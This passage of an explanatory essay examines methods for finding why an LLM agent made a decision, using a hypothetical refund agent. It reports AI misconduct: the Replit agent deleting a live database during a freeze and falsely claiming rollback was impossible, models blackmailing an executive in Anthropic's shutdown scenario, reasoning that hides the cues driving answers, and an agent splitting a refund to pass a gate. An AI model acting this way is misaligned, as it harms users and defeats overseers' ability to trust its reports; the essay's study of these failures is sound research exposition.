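| Pay | log 0.4 + 0.9 = −0.02 | log 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.30 |
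| Larger value | Pay | Escalate |

The note changed the agent's decision on this draw of the noise, but if the noise for paying had been 1.5, the agent would have paid with or without the note.

We can also work out how many of the payments depended on the note. With the note, the agent pays when the noise for paying exceeds the noise for escalating by more than log(0.6/0.4), which is 0.41. Without the note, the gap has to exceed log(0.7/0.3), which is 0.85. In 1,000 runs with the note, about 400 have a gap above 0.41 and end in a payment. About 300 of those also have a gap above 0.85, so the agent would have paid without the note too. In the other 100, it would have escalated. So if the noise stays the same, 25% of the payments depended on the note.

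A rerun gives a very different number, because it draws new noise. For a run that ended in a payment, an investigator could do any of four things:

| What the investigator does | How often the result is "escalate" |
|---|---|
| Keep the note and the noise (exact replay) | 0% |
| Keep the note, draw new noise | 60% |
| Remove the note, draw new noise | 70% |
| Remove the note, keep the noise | 25% |

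If an investigator deletes the note, runs the agent once and gets an escalation, that does not show that the note caused the payment, because the agent escalates 60% of the time even when nobody changes anything. Even many reruns, with and without the note, would not show whether this payment was one of the 25%.

Ravfogel and colleagues connect this to a distinction by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Intervening means changing something and measuring what happens in new cases. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a case that has already occurred if one thing had been different and everything else about it, including the chance events, had stayed the same. They complain that researchers working on language models often use the two terms loosely.

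Saving the seed is not always enough to reuse the noise. If an investigator keeps the first 50 tokens of an output and restarts at the 51st, the generator starts again from its first random number, so the 51st token gets the noise originally used for the first. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the generator's state at every token, which takes far less space than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.

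If nobody saved the noise, an algorithm from Ravfogel and colleagues can draw noise at random from all the values that would have produced the recorded text, then apply it to the changed model or prompt. Because many values fit, the result is a range of possible counterfactuals. For the refund agent, about a quarter of them would be escalations. The method needs the model's scores for every token, which an investigator can compute for an open-weight model but usually cannot get for a commercial one.

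Chatzi and colleagues tried shared noise on Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They replaced one word in each of 2,000 answers, twice per answer, and had the models write the rest again. The new text stayed closer to the original with the original noise than with fresh noise. They also had Llama invent census records for 114 people. Changing a person's sex and keeping the noise suggested a bias that the median incomes, which were the same for men and women, did not show. When the researchers changed a man's sex to female, his income usually stayed the same or fell, and when they changed a woman's sex to male, her income usually stayed the same or rose.

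### Why outputs cannot settle the noise model

The 25% depends on the assumption that the software uses Gumbel noise, and there are other ways to draw a token with the right probabilities. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes a sampler that uses a single random number between 0 and 1 for each token. Suppose the refund agent escalates if the number is below 0.6 with the note, or below 0.7 without it. Without the note, payments with a number between 0.6 and 0.7 would have been escalations, and these are a quarter of the payments, as before.

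Suppose the software reverses the order when the note is missing, so that the agent pays if the number is below 0.3. The agent still pays 30% of the time without the note, but every payment made with the note had a number of at least 0.6 and so would have been an escalation without it. The share of payments that depended on the note rises from 25% to 100%, while the odds stay the same. Such a sampler is unlikely to be written, but you could not distinguish it from the others by rerunning the agent with fresh draws, however many times you did so. The odds only establish that the share is at least 25%, because removing the note lowers the payment rate from 40% to 30%.

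Both groups acknowledge this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise mainly by precedent, since it fits a long-standing model of how people choose between options. Chatzi and colleagues prefer it for a property called counterfactual stability. If a change to the prompt makes the chosen token more likely relative to the alternatives, the model chooses the same token again under the same noise. In their example, a model that chooses A over B when their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 must still choose A when they are 0.7 and 0.3. This is a reasonable requirement for a counterfactual, but they also cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application and must be justified by knowledge of the field.

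A shop that runs its own model can look up which sampler it uses and work out what that program would have done. But the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, which is not what a customer is asking about when they complain that the agent favours priority accounts. Two shops with the same model, prompt and odds could reach different conclusions about whether the note caused a payment, only because they use different samplers.

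### Tokens and actions

These methods also have a problem with real agents, because an action usually takes many tokens and the same token can mean different things. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it chooses 2. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. A method that works on tokens makes "2" more likely because the agent chose it before, and so predicts that a cautious agent would be reckless.

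When the refund agent writes free text, shared noise could reproduce an opening sentence such as "Let me look at your account" but not the later decision to pay or escalate. And if removing the note makes an early sentence one word longer, the noise saved for the fortieth token now applies to a different point in the text.

Pona and colleagues address this by labelling each action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". They use the observed label to infer how chance must have affected the choice of label, and then predict the label in the changed situation. Finally, they select an action that fits the predicted label, weighted by how likely the model is to take it there. In the lion example this favours options 1 and 3, the cautious ones. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works on commercial models whose scores are not available.

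In one test, the researchers altered the internal state of GPT2-XL, an old and small model, to change the subjects of 250 short biographies it had written from men to women. This was not supposed to affect the person's profession. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token method and in 4% with labels. In a test on the emotion that a comment expresses, the rates were 37% and 5% for the newer Llama 3.2 1B. These gaps are large, but they partly follow from the design, because the label method starts from the observed label and tries to preserve it, and the score measures how often the label stayed the same.

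Someone also has to choose the labels. If the shop uses "paid" and "escalated", one payment of $340 and two of $170 count as the same action. If it uses "generous" and "strict", a $50 voucher might count as generous as well as the payments, which could change the answer about whether the note mattered. Pona and colleagues can have another language model find the labels, but when they did this on the emotion test with Llama, the label changed in 41% of cases, compared with 67% for the token method.

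Exact replay avoids all these choices because it changes nothing. If the shop reruns the recorded prompts on the recorded model and gets the same text bit for bit, that is strong evidence that the run happened as the log describes, since an altered transcript or a different model would be unlikely to match. But the replay reproduces the note, the customer's complaint, the agent's remarks and the payment together, so it can't show whether the note influenced the payment.

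## The reasons an agent states

Suppose the refund agent's transcript contains the sentence "This is a priority customer, so an exception to the limit applies", followed by the request to pay $340. The next day a manager asks the agent why it paid, and it replies that it wanted to reward the customer's loyalty. Both statements give a reason for the payment, which an exact replay does not, but either reason could be wrong.

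### Before and after the action

The sentence about the exception was in the model's input when the model generated the payment request, so it could have made the payment more likely. The model generated its reply to the manager later, from the old transcript with the manager's question added, so that reply could not have affected the payment.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which reasoning changed an agent's actions. Agents had to move files, some of which were locked. In one version, the history included a file's lock status and a later notice that it had changed. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, moved the now-locked file in 17 pairs of cases and the unlocked file in 4. When it wrote reasoning first, it moved the now-locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. The researchers also gave the model reasoning that contradicted the history,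 and its next command depended strongly on that reasoning.

### What makes a stated reason faithful

A stated reason is faithful if it matches what influenced the decision. An unfaithful reason can still be plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, and it can still influence the action.

For example, the refund agent might write "The customer has waited a long time, so I will pay" when the priority note made the difference and the wait had no effect. The sentence is plausible, and it probably has some influence, because a model that has just written "I will pay" is more likely to request a payment. But it is unfaithful, because it gives the wait as the reason and omits the note. If the agent later tells the manager correctly that the note made the difference, that account is faithful even though it came too late to influence the decision.

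Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's stated reasoning influences its answer by editing the reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and checking whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. If an answer stays the same however the reasoning is edited, the model probably didn't use that reasoning to reach it. But an answer that does change could still depend on something the reasoning never mentions.

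### Planting a reason

Investigators rarely know the true reason for a decision, so they usually cannot check the stated reason against it. Hint experiments address this by planting a reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The features shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

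Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to that wrong answer, and found 10,276 such cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

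Young also used a second method, which counted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The table omits the sixth hint, which only reordered the options, because it added no text to acknowledge.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
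| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. A model could write "The professor thinks it's B, but let me work through it" and then answer B. That sentence contains the keyword but doesn't admit that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Different definitions may also partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, although Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed in between. A percentage from one of these experiments is therefore hard to apply to another setting, especially to a refund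 agent.

The influence count may also include switches that happened by chance, even at temperature 0, because Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. In those cases, reasoning that correctly left out the hint would be scored as unfaithful.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all an investigator gets from a commercial model. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the prompt asked the models to select one option, so they had little reason to discuss anything else.

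*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to answer B. Its reasoning would accurately record the arguments and omit only what led the model to look for them. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a description of intermediate steps, but it helps the shop less, because the shop wants to know whether the priority note led the agent to look for an exception.

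### Cues that come from a tool

In hint experiments, the hint is usually in the user's message, whereas the refund agent finds the priority note in a database result. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, using 15 open-weight models and 100 scenarios, including a county vote on resettling refugees. They added a cue about the user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative. The same words appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that the researchers had written into the transcript. Some cues were plain summaries, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

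A judge then checked whether the answer followed the cue and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the cue. Mentioning the cue did not count as stating the decision. Among answers that followed the cue, all 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A terse account note might work more like the raw material than like a summary.

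Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer did not reliably narrow the gap in unstated use of cues. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because they left more decisions unstated when the cue was in the user's message.

Some of the explanations that don't mention the cue may be accurate, because the experiment did not establish that the cues changed the answers. The researchers kept only cases where the model had stayed uncommitted without the cue, but it might have taken a side on another run without the cue. Every scenario had cues for both sides, and answers followed the cue 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. A model that ignored the cues and always picked a side would agree with them about half the time.

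### When a task is too hard without reasoning

An agent needs very little reasoning to treat a note as grounds for an exception. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that reasoning text is much more informative when the model needs it to do the task.

METR's researchers chose maths problems that a model had failed in ten out of ten attempts and whose answers were hard to guess, then gave it a clue to each answer. If the model got a problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. There were 131 kinds of clue. In one, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and one remarks that adding 4 to the brainteaser's solution gives the target answer. For each clue, the researchers estimated how much probability the model assigned to the right answer before writing any reasoning. If this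 was 1% or less, they classed the clue as one that required reasoning.

They examined 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Even those three may have been labelling errors. A model could pass this standard by doing either, which makes it looser than the standard in most hint experiments. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model that claims it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7, would pass because it shows the steps, even though it invented the dream. When the researchers used a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

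The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's tests were so simple that the models could get the answer from them without any reasoning. This may explain much of the low rate at which models acknowledge hints in such experiments, because there is little need to write out a step that a model can do without writing.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning and judge whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It worked well even for simple clues, but detection is probably easier than usual on hard maths, because an honest solution needs a long derivation and a model that copied the answer has none to show. Gema and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for signs that an answer had been tailored to a preference. Given one tailored and one untailored transcript, it would score the tailored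 one higher about 71 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well improved this by no more than 2 points when the cue was in the user's message, and did not detectably improve it when the cue came from a tool.

For the $340 payment, reasoning that never mentions the note is weak evidence that the note had no effect. Splitting the refund into two payments of $170 to get past a gate would have taken some planning, so the agent's reasoning would be more likely to contain traces of the plan. But METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and it acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

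### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models by scoring the final result and making the text that led to a high score more likely. The score is the same whether or not the text gave the model's real reason. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when this kind of training led models to use hints more often to earn reward, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A rate that stays low while hint use rises does not show that training lowered it, although Young takes it as evidence that the training actively separates behaviour from stated reasons. Chen and colleagues also found that training on outcomes made reasoning modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off.

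Scoring the reasoning text itself could do more damage. If a developer penalises the refund agent whenever its reasoning mentions making an exception to the limit, the agent could avoid the penalty by escalating large refunds or by paying them without mentioning an exception. Both earn the same score, but in the second case the shop loses the sentence that would have alerted it to the exception.

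A related problem is that a model trained to disclose its reasons may learn mainly to mention the kinds of cue that researchers plant. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

### An explanation given afterwards

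In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software-development platform. The agent deleted the project's live database during a freeze on code changes. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", had "panicked" and had run database commands without permission.

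A log of commands and permissions could confirm or refute what the agent said about the commands, but nobody could check its claim that it panicked. People who cause accidents often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could produce the word whether or not anything in its computation resembled panic.

The agent also made a claim that Lemkin could check. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He later found that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said rollbacks included database changes. This mistake is a good reason not to accept the agent's story about panic on its word, though it does not prove the story false.

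Replit could take steps to prevent a repeat without establishing the agent's motive. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to Fortune (2025).

Most accounts that agents give afterwards are more routine, such as the summary at the end of a programming task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with logs of tool calls from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. A low figure is partly expected, because a useful summary leaves out most file reads and searches. The method also lowered the figure by matching each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" would count for a single test run even if the agent had run them ten times.

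More worryingly, the further the agent departed from its original plan, the more closely the summaries resembled that plan relative to the log. If this holds for other agents, summaries would be least reliable in the runs that investigators most want to understand. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it could not show whether any particular statement was false. The researchers also tried to measure false claims by having a language model check claims against the log. When they reviewed 99 of its verdicts by hand, they accepted only 36 claims, whereas the model had accepted 66, so they drew no conclusions from that measure.

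### Can a model describe its own decisions?

The manager's question might still be worth asking if the model can detect something about its decision that an outside reader cannot. This is possible in principle, because the model processes the old transcript again when it answers, and its internal computation contains more information than the words do. Researchers call this advantage privileged access.

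Karvonen and colleagues tested for it with a large set of behaviours whose causes they had investigated by experiment. In one, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

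The researchers then showed models their own transcripts and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. Training on examples made the models much better at this, and about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given only the transcript. To test whether the improvement came from privileged access or ordinary learning, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did, so there was no evidence of privileged access.

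Other evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues (2026) found privileged access in an experiment with hints. They also cite two papers led by Mayne, one from 2025 on how unreliably models explain what would change their answers, and one from 2026 arguing that self-explanations help predict behaviour. These claims can both be true, since an explanation can be useful without coming from special knowledge.

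Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour freely. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained models would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The manager can reasonably ask the refund agent, or a different model that has read the transcript, for possible reasons for the payment. Neither answer would establish that the customer's loyalty influenced it.

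### Reading the model's activations

Between reading its input and producing a token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Someone with access to the model can record them and look for information that the text leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for this that consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild it from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to contain information about the activation, although individual statements in them can still be wrong.

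Karvonen and colleagues summarise a case from that paper in which a calculator tool returned a wrong result. The model gave the correct answer without mentioning the discrepancy. Its activations suggested that it had already solved the problem while reading it and had trusted its own result over the calculator's. The transcript did not include this explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess it from a description of the behaviour alone.

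Activations can also contradict the text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool. They recorded activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the model would call a tool. The classifier scored above 0.9 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

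To test whether this early signal affected the decision, they averaged the activations from cases where the model called a tool, subtracted the average from cases where it did not, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations in new cases:

```
v = average(tool) − average(no tool)
new activation = old activation + α × v
```

A larger α pushes the model harder towards calling a tool, and subtracting the difference pushes it away. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Normally, the model wrote in its reasoning that the tool could not play music, and it declined. When the researchers added the difference, the model raised the same problem but then wrote that the user might want the volume tool and that it should set the volume to 100. In the written reasoning, the tool call appeared to follow from an interpretation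 of the request, but the researchers knew that their change to the activations had caused it.

At the strongest settings, the push reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A similar push based on an unrelated distinction reversed none.

The paper concludes that models can encode a choice before they begin to reason. That is probably right for many of these cases, but the experiment does not show that the reasoning had no effect on the decision. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the altered text may have helped to change the decision. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it wrote reasoning and only 29% when it did not. The early prediction is also less surprising because the prompt already lists the available tools, and an activation that encodes "no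 suitable tool" would predict most refusals.

Activations may add little to what transcripts show about ordinary behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from transcripts which edits to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with any of three tools for reading activations, including the one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tool had helped find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Here, their output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the two-model tool's descriptions made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases.

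The shop would have the same difficulty with the refund. It would need a model whose activations it can record, which rules out most commercial services. Even then, finding "priority customer" in the activations would be weak evidence that the note affected the payment, because the agent had read the note and would probably have represented it either way.

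## Testing a stated reason by running the model again

The shop can test whether the priority note mattered by changing something and running the agent many times. It can keep the transcript up to a chosen sentence and have the model write the rest again, which researchers call resampling, or it can delete the note and start the case over. Either way, the investigator counts how often the agent pays and compares that with how often it pays when nothing has changed.

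### Why one transcript is not enough

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought cannot show what caused a decision. A cause changes how often an outcome occurs across all the texts the model could have written. The refund transcript shows that the sentence about the exception came before the payment, but the agent might have paid just as often after writing something else.

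The outcome can even go against the reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) sampled continuations at points along the reasoning of 16 open-weight models to estimate how likely each answer was at each point. In some runs the correct answer was still the most likely one when the reasoning ended, but the model gave a wrong answer. The refund payment could be a similar case. If 60 of 100 continuations of the agent's reasoning lead to escalation, an investigator who reads only the run that ended in a payment will look for a reason to pay in reasoning that usually leads to escalation.

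The method comes from a study of maths problems by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten problems that a small open-weight model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each. One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits, so the model starts towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. At sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply.

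Earlier researchers measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. That approach misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has only just made the plan and hasn't done the conversion. Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work changed the final answer more than sentences that did calculations. Once the model has a plan, it will often do the same calculations in every continuation.

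### Measuring the effect of a sentence

To measure the effect of "This is a priority customer, so an exception to the limit applies", an investigator would:

1. cut the transcript just before the sentence and have the model write the rest 100 times
2. set aside any continuation that begins with a sentence of much the same meaning
3. cut the transcript just after the sentence and have the model write the rest 100 times
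4. compare how often the agent pays in the two sets.

The second step is necessary because a continuation that begins "Priority customers can have exceptions" still contains the idea, so it doesn't show what happens when the idea is absent. Bogdan and colleagues use software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They count two sentences as different if their lists are less similar than those of the median pair in the data.

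For the comparison, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
importance = Σ q(a) × log( q(a) / p(a) )
```

The sum runs over the possible outcomes a. The share of continuations that end in outcome a is p(a) with the sentence and q(a) without it. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows as they become more different.

Suppose the refund agent pays in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 30% without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. Suppose also that the agent writes this sentence in 20% of its runs when the account has the note, and never when it doesn't. The agent then pays in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of runs with the note and 30% of runs without it, the same rates as in the earlier sections. A note that raises the payment rate by only 10 points overall could therefore work through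 a sentence that raises it by 50 points in the 20% of runs where it appears.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out that the KL divergence does not show the direction of a change. From a value of 0.58, the shop could not tell whether the sentence made a payment more or less likely. With more than two outcomes, changes among outcomes that nobody is asking about can also raise the value. They instead use the change in the outcome's probability, compared with all continuations from the point before the sentence, including those that repeat it. For the refund sentence, that is 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points.

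Du and colleagues also found that similar-looking sentences can have very different effects. In one solution to a geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, the chance of it reaching its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

### When a removed idea comes back

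After an investigator deletes the sentence about the exception, the model may write the same idea three sentences later. If this happened in half of the continuations, the agent would pay in 55% of them instead of 30%. The sentence's apparent effect would fall from 50 percentage points to 25, although its real effect had not changed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Altering or deleting a single step usually made little difference, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from the other steps.

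A deleted idea can reappear when the model continues, so Macar and colleagues delete it repeatedly. After each deletion, they have the model continue and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is close enough, they cut the text there and have the model continue again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds before it stops reappearing. They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

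This correction can introduce its own error because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. A refund agent that escalates immediately has little chance to mention an exception, so quick escalations could be overrepresented among the continuations without the idea. That would make the sentence look more influential than it is, so a low score on this measure is more convincing than a high one.

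### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. An AI agent called Alex manages email for a consulting firm. At 4:53 pm it reads that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm and replace it with another system. Only an executive named Kyle Johnson can stop this, and other emails reveal that he is having an affair. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), several models in Anthropic's tests, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail Johnson.

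Transcripts from this scenario contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which suggests that the model blackmailed Kyle to save itself. To test this, Macar and colleagues used four open-weight reasoning models, two from the Qwen family, one from DeepSeek and one based on Llama. For each model, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations at every sentence. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and to label the role of each sentence in the reasoning.

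Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in a decision with two outcomes, one of which occurs 40% of the time. Sentences that made a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, mattered more. All the categories had looked about equally important under the simple measure, which ignores ideas that come back.

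The researchers also inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, and the blackmail rate barely changed. They suggest that the self-preservation sentences the model writes are mostly justifications that don't affect its decision.

The labelling rules strengthen this result, because GPT-4.1-mini had to label any plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation. But the paper's example of an ordinary planning sentence, a plan to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels the wipe", already includes the aim of avoiding the wipe. The emails announcing the wipe also stayed in the prompt throughout. So the experiment is good evidence that declarations about survival had little effect, but much weaker evidence about whether the prospect of being wiped led to the blackmail. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether current models try to preserve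 themselves.

The scenario may be less useful for testing newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication in which none of four models chose blackmail, and recommends harder, less widely known scenarios. But it ran each model only three times per condition, and a model that blackmails half the time would refuse three times in a row one time in eight.

### Text the model would have written itself

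An investigator can also insert a sentence instead of deleting one. Earlier researchers, such as Lanham and colleagues, edited a model's reasoning from outside. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write that text at that point, and on-policy if it plausibly could.

The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or other runs of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. Off-policy insertions mostly changed the blackmail rate very little, while on-policy insertions changed it much more and, for some kinds of sentence, eliminated blackmail.

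The examples suggest that some of the difference may come from what the sentences mean and not from who wrote them. In one run, someone wrote "Actually, I'm not sure about this" to insert into the reasoning, and the model carried on as before. In another, the model had been speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. After the on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative", the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board about business risks. This second sentence fits its context, but it also objects to a specific idea.

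The advantage was also less clear in other measurements. Immediately after an insertion, the model changed its plan in 64.7% of cases with handwritten sentences and 67.4% with on-policy ones. In maths problems, on-policy sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. For the refund agent, an insertion with no effect proves little. If the shop inserts "Exceptions are not allowed" and the agent still pays, the agent may have passed over a sentence that didn't fit.

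### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Replacing a long stretch of reasoning has a much larger effect than inserting one handwritten sentence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took 396 pairs of decisions that had ended in different actions and put the beginning of the reasoning from one decision after the prompt from the other. The model assigned a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt. In the file-moving experiment in *Computation, Not Memory*, neither filler text nor an accurate table of the locks helped as much as the model's own reasoning.

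Macar and colleagues used transplants to study hints that the reasoning never mentions. They gave an open-weight DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 points, they selected one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the text after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. They then placed each piece after the same question without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times.

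The model gave the hinted answer more often as the piece got longer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to check a step, so an investigator may not find a sentence that is a lie.

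The gradual increase is weak evidence for this by itself. The researchers selected texts that ended in the hinted answer, and a text that ends in answer B tends to lead towards B whether or not a hint influenced it. The change in how often the model wrote "Wait" is better evidence, because it comes from comparing reasoning with and without hints.

The shop could do the same with the refund agent by taking the reasoning from many runs with the note and pairing it with a prompt that omits the note. If the agent still paid 40% of the time, the note would be influencing it through the written reasoning. If the rate fell to 30%, the written reasoning alone would not be enough to reproduce the note's effect. Some of the reasoning would mention a note that was no longer in the prompt, which could confuse the model. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing texts that did not mention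 the hint.

### Recurring sentences in job decisions

A company that is responsible for thousands of its agent's decisions may want to know which considerations generally influence them. Macar and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-8B, which read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to interview for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, and changed only the name on each to suggest a Black or White man or woman.

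For each résumé and name, the researchers generated 500 reasoning texts, then only one continuation from each sentence. One continuation gives almost no information about its sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences from all the texts on the same résumé and averaged the results within each group. A group's effect was the average change in the rate of "yes" after the model wrote a sentence from that group.

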